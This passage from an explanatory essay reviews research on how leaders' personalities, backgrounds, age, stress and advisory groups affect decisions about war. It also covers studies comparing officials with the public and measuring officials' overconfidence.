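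These results seem to support Harden's but don't independently replicate them. Excitement-seeking is one of the five facets in the narcissism score he used. All three studies also rely on the same experts' ratings of the same presidents, so any bias in those ratings would affect all three.

Lilienfeld and colleagues had used the questionnaires in 2012 to study fearless dominance, a mixture of social boldness, calm under pressure and indifference to danger that psychologists often treat as one part of psychopathy. Presidents who scored higher on it received better ratings from historians for leadership, persuasiveness and handling crises. This is some evidence that the trait can be useful in a crisis, but the ratings don't measure whether presidents used force. Historians who think a president was a great leader may also be inclined to describe him as bold, which could explain some of the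 link.

Keren Yarhi-Milo collected new ratings for a different trait, self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to the impression it makes on others. She argues that leaders high in self-monitoring are more willing to fight for their country's reputation for resolve. She recruited 68 presidential historians for the ratings, according to a review in Inside Story. Kennedy, Johnson, Reagan and especially Clinton scored high, while Carter, Ford and George H. W. Bush scored relatively low. Apart from Reagan, the high scorers are also above average in Harden's narcissism ranking, and the low scorers are below average. The two traits may overlap, or historians may share a general picture of which presidents cared about appearances. Either way, it would be hard to tell from American presidents alone which trait matters more.

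Leadership trait analysis scores what leaders said at the time, so it does not depend on historians' memories. Margaret Hermann designed it to measure seven traits, including distrust of others and need for power. Scorers use interview answers where possible, because leaders prepare them less than speeches. Distrust is the share of a leader's references to people outside their own group that express doubt or suspicion. Need for power is the share of verbs that show the leader trying to gain, keep or regain influence over someone. Hermann's program for scoring complexity agreed poorly with hand scoring.

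In a 1980 study of 45 heads of government, Hermann found that nationalism, distrust, a high need for power, a strong belief in one's control over events and low conceptual complexity tended to go together. Governments whose leaders had these traits were more inclined to act independently, while those whose leaders had the opposite traits worked more with other states. David Winter similarly found in 1987 that presidents whose inaugural addresses contained more images of power were more likely to take the United States into war.

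A leader's circumstances can influence what they say, as they influence integrative complexity, although hindsight can't change words already spoken. A prime minister with a hostile neighbour has good reason to sound distrustful and is also more likely to end up in a war. A distrust score based on these words would then predict conflict even if the prime minister were otherwise a trusting person.

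### Soldiers and rebels in office

A more reliable approach uses facts about leaders' lives that don't require anyone to judge their character. Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis built the LEAD dataset (Leader Experience and Attribute Descriptions), which covers more than 2,400 leaders in power between 1875 and 2004. It records their military service, education, occupation, marriages and children, among other things. Because it includes so many leaders from every kind of state, the results no longer depend on one or two presidents.

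*How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014) found that the leaders most likely to start militarized disputes and wars were former rebels and people who had served in the military without seeing combat. One explanation is that people who serve without fighting learn to see force as a normal tool of policy but don't experience its harm firsthand. Former rebels have already risked their lives, and those who became national leaders usually saw that risk lead to success.

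*He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, Serwer's (2016) review of *Why Leaders Fight* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015), reports that leaders who came to power in a coup were also more likely to start wars, while education, poverty and birth order mattered less. A leader's background generally made more difference in autocracies than in democracies, probably because fewer people can stop an autocrat. The dataset contains too few women for firm conclusions, but those who did reach power seemed about as likely as men to go to war.

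A risky past does not always lead to war. José Figueres Ferrer took power in Costa Rica by winning a civil war in 1948, and then abolished the army. Woodrow Wilson's background suggested caution, but he led the United States into the First World War. Serwer also criticises the coding of some wars in the dataset behind the book, which treats the Croatian president, Franjo Tudjman, as having started the Bosnian war and largely leaves out the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic's responsibility. Mistakes like this matter less in a study of thousands of leaders than they would in a study of 19, unless they tend to affect the same kind of leader.

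A link between leaders' life histories and their use of force also doesn't show what causes what. States in dangerous regions are more likely to conscript their young men, so more of their future leaders will have served in the military. Those states will also have more disputes, so danger could explain both. But danger can't easily explain why service without combat mattered more than service with combat, since leaders who have seen combat tend to come from states that have fought wars. That makes the finding more convincing than a simple link between military service and war would be.

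### Turning a life into a single score

Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force*, combined facts of this kind into one score for each leader, using a method from school testing. Exam questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. A statistical model can use the pattern of right answers to estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student.

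Carter and Smith treated each fact about a leader's past as an exam question and willingness to use force as the ability. Their simplest version has eleven items, which cover military service, combat, wars won and lost, a military career and education, rebellion, and whether the leader took power by irregular means such as a coup. The probability that a leader has a given item in their past is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(θ − α)))

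where θ is the leader's willingness to use force, α is how "difficult" the item is and β is how well it separates warlike leaders from peaceful ones. For military service, α is 0.94 and β is close to 1. A leader with an average score of 0 therefore has a 28% chance of having served, and one with the highest score, about 2, has a 74% chance. Estimating θ means running this in reverse, by finding the value that makes the leader's actual past most likely. To tell the model which end of the scale was which, Carter and Smith marked Adolf Hitler as warlike and the Dalai Lama as peaceful.

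The scores predict disputes. The coefficients imply that states whose leaders had the most peaceful backgrounds started a militarized dispute in about 14% of years, against 33% for those with the most warlike backgrounds. For starting an international crisis, the figures are about 3% and 13%. Military service alone also predicts disputes, with disputes in about 24% of years for leaders who had served and 16% for those who had not.

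One of Carter and Smith's aims was to derive a measure independently of leaders' participation in conflicts, but their larger versions, with up to 36 background items, don't fully achieve this. For 14 items, such as being a lawyer or having many children, it wasn't obvious whether the trait should count as warlike, so Carter and Smith decided by checking how each one correlated with starting disputes. Being a lawyer counts towards peace, for example, because lawyers had started fewer disputes. Testing the resulting score against disputes is therefore partly circular. Even with this advantage, the 36-item version predicted the start of crises less well than the 11-item one.

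A different weakness of the simple version is that it gives practically the same score to every leader with none of the eleven items in their past, and most leaders have few or none. Neville Chamberlain and Margaret Thatcher had neither served in the military nor joined a rebellion, so the model could not distinguish between them. Yet Chamberlain tried hard to avoid war with Germany in 1938, and Thatcher sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982.

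### Does age make leaders more warlike?

Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. They found that older leaders were more likely both to start disputes and to escalate them, even though aggression tends to decline with age, especially in men. The exception was personalist regimes, in which one ruler holds power rather than a party or institution, and where the risk of conflict declined with the leader's age. To explain the general pattern, they argued that older leaders in democracies may start conflicts because they are running out of time to leave a legacy.

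Voters' fears may affect how old a leader they choose, as well as how dominant. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2023), in *Leader age and international conflict*, point out that the public may prefer an older, more experienced candidate when it expects conflict. Older leaders would then have more conflicts even if they were better than younger leaders at avoiding them.

Suppose half of all countries are safe and half are in danger, and voters choose the older candidate in 30% of the safe countries and 70% of the endangered ones. Suppose also that an older leader cuts the chance of a dispute by a fifth in both groups.

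| | Younger leader | Older leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dispute in a safe country | 10% | 8% |
| Chance of a dispute in an endangered country | 30% | 24% |
| Average over all countries with such a leader | 16% | 19.2% |

Older leaders are more peaceful in both kinds of country, but they look more warlike overall because more of them govern countries in danger.

### Elections that could have gone either way

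Bertoli and colleagues tried to remove this bias by studying elections in which candidates of very different ages nearly tied. Luck probably decided these elections, so countries where the older candidate narrowly won should face about as much danger, on average, as countries where the older candidate narrowly lost. Any later difference in conflict between the two groups probably comes from who won.

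Countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate had narrowly won. For democracies, this result contradicts the 2005 finding by Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, and it deserves more weight because the comparison is fairer. It can't apply directly to autocracies, which don't hold close elections, so the 2005 finding could still be right about them. The outcomes also differ slightly, since the 2005 study looked at which state started or escalated a dispute.

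In an earlier study of close presidential elections, *Is There a War Party?* (2019), the same three researchers found that electing right-wing candidates made states more aggressive. States were also much more likely to start disputes after a challenger's party won, particularly in the new leader's first year.

Bertoli and Hazlett (2025) explain in *Seeing Like a District* that comparing close elections estimates the effect of electing one type of candidate, together with everything else that tends to come with that type, so it doesn't show that age itself made the difference. Older candidates may have more experience in government, or may more often belong to the party already in power, in which case part of the calm under older leaders could come from continuity in office. Bertoli and Hazlett found that 17 of 28 recent articles using this method in three leading journals were inconsistent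 about what it measures.

They argue that the combined effect of age and experience is often the more useful one. Someone who wants to know what to expect if the older candidate wins doesn't need to separate the two, because the country gets both. A scientist who wants to know whether ageing makes people more cautious would need other evidence that separates them.

In a 2009 study, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875. Whether a bullet kills a leader or narrowly misses is mostly luck and has little to do with how dangerous the country's situation is, so the comparison shows the effect of suddenly losing a leader. Assassinations affected the intensity of small conflicts, which suggests that the person in charge makes some difference. This method doesn't show which of the person's traits mattered, and an assassination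 may change a country in ways that an ordinary change of leader would not.

Nobody has yet tested narcissism with methods like these. Harden's rankings cover only people who won the presidency, so they can't show what would have happened had the other candidate won. Since the late 2010s the political scientist Alessandro Nai has been collecting expert ratings of the personalities of winning and losing candidates in elections around the world. Experts who rate candidates before any of them has faced a crisis in office can't be influenced by how it ended. Researchers could then compare countries where the more narcissistic candidate narrowly won with those where that candidate narrowly lost. Close national elections are uncommon and wars between states are rarer still, so collecting enough cases may take decades, and researchers will probably have to use disputes short of war as the outcome.

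## Whether officials decide like the people in experiments

If it matters who holds office, it may also matter that most people in the experiments have never held office. Students put their hands in ice water and then gambled for a few euros, and Americans at home chose whether to bomb an imaginary Iranian city. Politicians and officials reach their posts through years of competition and training, so critics object that we can learn little about them from such experiments.

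Experience could make officials better judges of danger, since a diplomat who has seen many ultimatums can compare a new one with them. But people learn from experience only if they find out whether they were right, and in foreign policy they often don't. Selection could matter too, because someone who has won several elections has taken risks that paid off and may expect the next risk to pay off.

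Officials also have to answer for their decisions, which might make them careful. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think harder when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. Politicians usually know what their audience wants and have often taken a position already, and in those conditions people tend to tell the audience what it wants to hear or defend what they have already said. People who face pressure every week may also get used to it.

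We can't tell from this objection whether officials are more or less biased than volunteers. To find out, researchers have to run the same experiment on both.

### The same experiment on two groups

In a 2022 meta-analysis of experiments of this kind, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how much each treatment changed the answers of elites and the public. In a hypothetical experiment, reading about an adversary's broken promise might raise support for an air strike by 10 percentage points among the public and 15 among elites. Kertzer tested whether gaps like this were larger than chance would produce.

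Of the 162 gaps Kertzer measured between the two groups, 39 (24%) were statistically significant. With that many tests, about eight would be significant by chance even if the groups always responded identically. After he corrected for this, 19 (11.7%) were still significant.

He also compared the opinions of 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the American public, surveyed between 1975 and 2018. The two groups' opinions matched poorly in some years, with a correlation of only 0.38 in 2016. Once he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups, the correlation was at least 0.76 in every survey. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from differences in things like education, age and income. If so, volunteers who resemble officials in these ways are better substitutes for them than students are.

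Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reran the analysis with a preregistered plan. They dropped 23 comparisons they thought didn't belong, such as tests of whether a newspaper opinion piece on one issue changed views on a different one. They also pooled treatments that were nearly the same. Of the 90 comparisons left, 21 (23%) showed a significant gap after correction. That is twice Kertzer's share but still a minority, and they concluded that his finding held.

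They were more worried that most of the treatments had changed hardly anyone's answers. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. When a treatment affects neither group, their similar responses don't show that they think alike. Among the 30 treatments that affected elites, 19 (63%) affected them significantly more or less than the public.

That 63% is probably too high. Most elite samples are small, so an effect on elites has to look large to count as significant, and chance will have inflated some of the significant effects. An inflated effect on elites will almost automatically differ from the effect on the public. The true share of treatments that affect the two groups differently is probably between 12% and 63%.

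### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

Suppose news of a threat raises support for a strike by 10 percentage points among the public and by 20 among officials. A researcher surveys 1,000 members of the public and 100 officials and shows the news to half of each group. If support is near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects is about 21 points, so the researcher has only about a one in six chance of finding the difference statistically significant, even though officials react twice as strongly.

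Kertzer's 143 non-significant gaps could therefore include many real ones. To show that two groups are practically the same, researchers need an estimate precise enough to rule out any gap that would matter. Dreber and colleagues ruled out large effects of testosterone by testing 1,000 men, but few researchers can recruit that many officials.

Some of the significant gaps are also on important questions. Guntermann and Lenz cite Steven Rosenzweig's research on violence as an electoral tactic, which found that ordinary people expected voters to punish candidates who supported political violence, while politicians, if anything, thought that supporting it might help candidates. In 2006 Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz gave students and military officers the same foreign policy problem and found that they made very different decisions.

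### Sanctions and military strikes

In *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, Peez compared officials with the public during a real crisis. Between November 2022 and January 2023, 253 US executive branch staff and 1,004 members of the public said whether the United States should increase its sanctions on Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Some participants, chosen at random, first read that 80% of the public supported an increase.

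Without seeing the poll, 68.0% of the staffers and 54.8% of the public supported more sanctions. The poll raised support by 8.3 points among staffers and 15.6 points among the public. The difference between the groups is smaller when measured against the people who didn't already support more sanctions. The poll persuaded the equivalent of about a quarter of those staffers and about a third of those members of the public. Peez and Bethke (2023), in *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?*, suggest that the effect on staffers was small partly because many had probably already seen similar polls.

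The sample was large for a survey of officials but too small to measure the poll's effect precisely. If half of the 253 staffers saw the poll, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. The difference in support between staffers and the public before anyone saw the poll is more certain, though it shrank when Peez compared staffers with similar members of the public, as Kertzer's work would predict.

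The gap was much wider in a comparison of views on the use of force. In early 2023, Scholten and Zhirkov recruited 147 US State Department employees through LinkedIn advertisements and 985 members of the public through an online panel for *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (2025). Participants saw pairs of invented countries with randomly varied features and chose the one against which military action would be more justified. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed a country's chance of being chosen.

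| Feature of the country | Public | State Department employees |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy rather than autocracy | −3.3 | −15.9 |
| US ally | −5.9 | −21.4 |
| High trade with the United States | −0.6 | −7.6 |
| Strong military rather than weak | +4.1 | −2.1 |

The first two features pushed both groups in the same direction but influenced officials about four or five times as much. The public was also slightly more willing to strike a strong country than a weak one. Officials, if anything, leaned the other way, though that result could be chance.

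Inattention among the online volunteers may explain part of the gap. If a third of them clicked at random, every effect measured among them would be about a third too small. But four-fifths would have had to click at random to explain the whole gap for democracies, which is hard to believe. Education also explains some of it, because members of the public with a college degree were more reluctant to strike democracies than those without one (−5.4 points against −1.4). But even those with a degree were far less reluctant than the officials, all of whom had at least a college education.

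Scholten and Zhirkov leave open whether the officials knew more or had absorbed their department's way of thinking. Officials in another department might well answer differently. In Post's survey on limited nuclear strikes, for example, the military sample was much less willing than civilians to back down. For now, experiments on the public are probably a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect on officials, but a poor guide to its size.

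### How sure officials are

What leaders choose also depends on what they believe will happen. Johnson and McDermott's players were overconfident about how well they would do in a game about a war over diamonds, but most of them had never assessed foreign governments professionally. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested people with that professional experience.

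Between 2015 and 2023 Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth, surveyed 1,894 officials studying at four military colleges run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three-quarters were serving military officers, typically around the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes more than 90% took part, so the results don't depend on a small group who chose to respond.

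Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman collected 63,130 such estimates to see whether the officials were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the statements they rated 70% likely were true.

The officials' estimates were badly calibrated. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they gave a chance of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some officials used words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

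Friedman also gave 775 online volunteers the same survey as one class at the US National War College. The table compares these volunteers with the officials and with the members of the public who made forecasts for the Good Judgment Project, a large study of geopolitical prediction.

| Rated chance that a statement was true | Officials: share true | Online volunteers: share true | Good Judgment Project: share true |
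|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials did little better than the online volunteers. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters did much better, but they answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't prove they were better judges. Friedman has found similar overconfidence among undergraduates, master's students and finance workers, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*.

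Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the statement is true and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it is false. At 90%, one false statement adds as much to the total score as 81 true ones.

Now take 100 statements that officials rated 90% likely, of which 57 were true. The average score is

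(57 × 0.01 + 43 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.354.

Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better. Someone who always says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat that score.

Across all the statements, the officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge. But they lost the benefit of that knowledge through overconfidence, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

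### What overconfidence does to a crisis

Suppose the leader who can settle for 60 of the 100 disputed square kilometres has an adviser who says an ultimatum has a 90% chance of winning them all. The ultimatum then appears to be worth 90 square kilometres on average. If the adviser is as overconfident as Friedman's officials, the real chance is about 57%, so the ultimatum is worth only 57 and a leader who is indifferent to risk should settle.

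Overconfidence alone need not lead to escalation, because an overconfident adviser could also be too sure that the other side will fight. But the officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were considering. Friedman tested this by reversing questions. Half of one group estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two averages should add up to 100% or slightly less, but over 280 questions such pairs added up to 110%. A president who asks "Will the blockade work?" may therefore get a more hopeful answer than one who asks "Will it fail?"

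The overconfidence could be partly corrected. Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a two-minute account of how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not read it. The improvement was a quarter of a standard deviation, and nearly all of it came from being less certain. But even the trained officials would have scored better, on average, by answering 50% to everything. Friedman surveyed each person only once, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

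Officials may be less overconfident than this at work. Friedman's questions were quick and unfamiliar, whereas intelligence analysts spend days on a judgement and colleagues review it. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them too cautious. Studies of American analysts have found overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others.

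The choice of questions can also create overconfidence, because question writers tend to pick surprising facts. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues found that overconfidence almost disappeared when the questions were a random sample of the topic. Friedman's questions weren't a random sample, but overconfidence appeared in nearly every subject he covered. It was even stronger in the officials' forecasts, where nobody could have known which outcomes would be surprising. His results probably exaggerate how wrong a written intelligence estimate will be. They are a better guide to what a minister will say in a meeting called too suddenly for anyone to write an estimate.

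### Politicians and lost causes

The officials in Friedman's study were about as biased as the public, and elected politicians may be more biased. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision problems as ordinary citizens. The politicians made the usual errors at least as often as the citizens did.

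In one problem, Sheffer and colleagues had politicians and citizens vote on whether to extend a small loan programme. Sunk costs, meaning money or lives already spent that no decision can bring back, swayed politicians more than citizens, although they should not have influenced either group. Politicians also stuck more closely to whichever policy was described as the current one, and their choices depended a good deal on whether the options were described as gains or losses.

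A preference for the current policy could make politicians slower to start a war, and attention to sunk costs could make them slower to end one. Nixon's handling of the Vietnam War would fit the second effect, though evidence about a loan programme may not apply to war.

In another experiment, in 2017, Jona Linde and Barbara Vis offered Dutch members of parliament a series of gambles. The politicians' choices departed from a strict calculation of the odds in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but by somewhat less than other people's do. The gambles were also for real money, whereas the loan programme was a policy question, where politicians have habits and reputations to protect.

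Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, studied political and military leaders attending a Harvard programme for senior executives, along with ordinary people of similar backgrounds. He made some participants, chosen at random, worry about losing status. Participants then decided whether to keep putting money into a failing venture, in one case hypothetically and in another in a game with real payments. The fear of losing status made people more likely to keep investing, but it affected powerful people less.

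This result points the opposite way from the study by Sheffer and colleagues, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Renshon's leaders were mostly appointed officials and officers, who don't have to win the next election, and he tested how they reacted to a threat to their status. He could randomly assign the threat but not the power, so the leaders may have been steadier before they gained power. A seminar also can't threaten a leader's status nearly as much as defeat in a war, which can end a career and may lower the country's standing.

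### Are leaders less stressed?

The same problem arises with stress. In 2012 Gary Sherman, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, including Renshon, measured cortisol in the saliva of people attending executive programmes at Harvard, many of them military officers and government officials. Those who managed other people had lower cortisol and reported less anxiety than those who did not. In a second group, of 88 leaders, the more senior had lower cortisol than the more junior. The senior leaders also felt more in control, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

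There are at least three possible explanations. Calm people may be more likely to win promotion, having authority may make people calmer, or leaders may have got used to pressure. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure the same people before and after promotion. If cortisol was already low beforehand, the likely reason would be that calm people win promotion. If it fell soon after promotion, the effect of authority would be more likely, and if it fell slowly over years in the job, getting used to pressure would be.

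Laboratory evidence shows that some people, but not all, get used to repeated stress. In a 1995 experiment, Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues put 20 men through the speech and arithmetic test on five days. Thirteen had a clear cortisol response only on the first day or so, while the other seven kept responding strongly every day. If politics drives out people like those seven, leaders will be unusually good at getting used to pressure, and selection and habituation will both help explain how they differ from people in experiments.

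If leaders are less stressed because they have more control, they may lose that advantage in a crisis, when they most need it, because the outcome depends on an adversary they don't control. Erik Knight and Pranjal Mehta tested a similar idea in 2017 by giving volunteers high or low status before a stressful interview. High status reduced the volunteers' stress response when they thought the ranking was fixed, but increased it when they thought the ranking could change.

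The people in Sherman's study also ranked well below a president. In 2015 Andrew Olenski and two colleagues compared 279 elected heads of government with 261 runners-up who never held the office. Allowing for age, the winners lived about 2.7 years less after their last election than the runners-up. Nobody knows whether stress was the reason, but the result makes it harder to believe that holding the highest office protects people from stress.

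Sherman and colleagues also measured people on ordinary days at a university, and someone with low cortisol then may still react strongly to a shock. Even a weak cortisol reaction wouldn't reveal much about a leader's choices, since in the pooled experiments cortisol predicted neither how much people's thinking suffered nor how much risk they took.

Individual leaders can also react very differently from the average. Yitzhak Rabin had been a soldier for about 26 years when he collapsed in May 1967. He was used to combat, but he had never been chief of staff while his government decided whether to start a war.

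## How advisers and groups change a leader's choice

Rabin's collapse did not determine what Israel did in 1967, because the cabinet kept making decisions without him. Several people usually take part in a decision about war, so one person's bias does not necessarily bias the government's decision. Political scientists call this the aggregation problem, and critics of psychological explanations of war often cite it.

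Part of the problem is that consulting several advisers reduces the mistakes they make separately but not the ones they share, such as the overconfidence of Friedman's officials. Suppose five advisers each estimate an ultimatum's chance of success, and each is typically wrong by about 20 percentage points in either direction. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the five estimates will typically be wrong by only about 9 points. But if all five are also too optimistic by 10 points, the average will be too.

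Voting can reduce or increase the effect of a bias that advisers share. The table is for five advisers who vote independently, each of whom is 10 percentage points more likely to back an attack because of the bias.

| | Without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Each adviser's chance of backing an attack, if few want one | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of a majority for attack | 1% | 6% |
| Each adviser's chance of backing an attack, if opinion is even | 50% | 60% |
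| Chance of a majority for attack | 50% | 68% |

The bias matters most when opinion is evenly divided, as it was in the Israeli cabinet that May. Voting rules can also affect how a group bargains with an adversary. In the model in *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making*, a voting rule can make groups bluff more or less than standard game theory predicts, and behave more or less aggressively, depending on the stakes. An experiment that varied the stakes, group size and voting rule broadly supported the model.

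### Groupthink

In 1972 Irving Janis argued that a group can create errors of its own. Members of a close-knit group may want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. He called this groupthink.

Irving Janis's best-known case of groupthink is the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba and lost to Fidel Castro's forces within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, had opposed the plan in a memo to President Kennedy but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside and told him to stop arguing because the president had made up his mind.

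Janis thought groupthink was most likely when a cohesive group has no contact with outside experts, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no methodical way of working, and its members come from similar backgrounds. Stress makes groupthink worse if members see little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan. Janis therefore expected such a group to add to the harm that stress does.

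Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of the enemy. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some appoint themselves "mindguards", as Robert Kennedy did, and protect the leader from unwelcome views. The group then considers too few options, overlooks the risks of its preferred one and makes no plans for failure.

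### Do bad procedures lead to bad outcomes?

Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) made the first attempt at a more systematic test in *Decision Making during International Crises*, which examined how presidents handled 19 international crises after the Second World War. They counted how many of seven symptoms of poor decision-making each case showed, and outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to turn out worse on both measures.

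Outside experts, rather than the researchers, graded the outcomes. But the evidence about procedure came from accounts by people who knew how each crisis had ended, and people explaining a disaster will look hard for mistakes. Even if procedure made no difference, hindsight could produce a correlation of about 0.3 between symptoms and bad outcomes. That would happen if the number of symptoms typically varied by 1.5 between crises, half the crises ended badly, and hindsight added one symptom to each of those. The hardest crises could also produce both muddled meetings and bad results.

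Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented of the 19 crises Herek and colleagues had studied. He found that their sources looked incomplete given newer evidence, and he also challenged their criteria for good procedure. If their sources were inadequate for this crisis, they were probably no better for the others.

Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, re-examined the same 19 crises to find which conditions accompanied poor handling of information. They identified five: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, an inflated view of the group, closed minds and pressure towards uniformity. Stress was not among them, nor was group cohesion, which is central to Janis's theory.

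In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, whose outcomes were rated by 21 foreign policy experts. They report that stress and time pressure made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well the groups handled information. The structure of the group and its handling of information were both related to the outcomes. This is one of the few direct tests of stress in groups of real leaders, and it suggests that good procedures matter more than calm. But the researchers coded stress from case studies, so hindsight could have affected the results, and if nearly all the decisions were stressful, there was little variation in stress to compare.

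Researchers also disagree about what groupthink means. Ramon Aldag wrote in The Psychologist that he and Sally Fuller had found at least four views. If researchers disagree about whether a group must show all the symptoms or only some, a supporter of the theory can dismiss any failed test by saying it tested something else. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond fiasco*, compared the theory to Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which inspired a great deal of research but gained little support from it.

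Prospect theory may explain the fiascos more simply than groupthink does. Glen Whyte proposed it as an alternative, according to Esser's review, *Alive and well after 25 years* (1998). In Whyte's view, a group whose members all see a choice between a sure loss and a gamble will tend to gamble. Kennedy could have cancelled the Bay of Pigs invasion and accepted certain embarrassment, or gone ahead and hoped it would succeed. On this account, he and his advisers could have chosen to go ahead even if they weren't a close-knit group.

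### Three biases, alone and in groups

Whyte's explanation works only if a bias persists after group discussion. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, using three large experiments on biases that make people more likely to choose conflict.

- Reactive devaluation means thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. In 2002 Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported that Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by Israelis lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it.
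- The intentionality bias is a readiness to see harm as deliberate. If a neighbour's naval exercise blocks a shipping lane, people tend to assume that the neighbour meant to block it, though they wouldn't give it credit for an accidental benefit.
- People also take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as prospect theory predicts.

One study compared people who decided alone with groups that discussed the decision first. In some groups everyone had an equal say, and in others one member ranked above the rest, as a president does. Both kinds of group were as biased as individuals. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people, and slightly more prone to disagreement.

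This is to be expected if nearly everyone shares the biases, because a second opinion from someone who also distrusts the enemy's offer corrects very little, even if that person has a different background.

As with officials and the public, finding no significant difference between groups and individuals doesn't show that they are equally biased. Precise comparisons are especially hard with groups, because each group makes only one decision, however many members it has. Testing 100 individuals and 100 groups of five on each of two versions of a story would take 1,200 volunteers and could still leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that discussion doesn't remove these biases than that it never reduces them.

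Carly Wayne, one of the researchers behind the experiments, told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction. Kertzer thought group discussion was unlikely to stop Vladimir Putin from taking more military risks as the invasion of Ukraine went badly. But it isn't clear that Putin's advisers had much of a discussion. Three days before the invasion, he had the members of his security council state their support one by one on television, and rebuked the head of foreign intelligence for stumbling over his answer. The experiments are weak evidence about groups like that one, because volunteers have no careers to protect. Still, there is no obvious reason why frightened subordinates would correct a leader better than volunteers would.

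### Hawks in the room

Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, studied groups in which careers did matter. They collected records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, including 791 formal National Security Council meetings. They divided the records into 104,504 remarks by 1,134 people.

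Jost and colleagues needed to measure how hawkish each person was without relying on what the person argued in the meetings, since those arguments were part of what they wanted to explain. They used surveys of American foreign policy elites during the Cold War. The surveys contained 15 questions on matters such as using force to contain communism, and details about each respondent, including party, education, decade of birth, and military, combat and diplomatic experience. Jost and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how these details related to hawkish answers, then used it to predict a score for everyone in the meetings. They adjusted the scores because the two parties swapped positions on the use of force during the Cold War.

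Jost and colleagues print an excerpt from a 1954 meeting to show how their hawkishness scores work. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, scores 0.72, the treasury secretary, George Humphrey, 0.54 and Vice President Nixon 0.42. Radford speaks twice and the others once. Counting each adviser once would give an average of 0.56, but they count each remark, which gives 0.60. A hawk who speaks more often therefore raises the meeting's average.

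Scores based on biography are a crude measure of advisers' views. In April 1954 Nixon said publicly that the United States might have to send troops to Indochina, while Humphrey was better known for wanting to cut the defence budget. Random errors like these would usually make a link between advisers and decisions harder to detect rather than create a false one.

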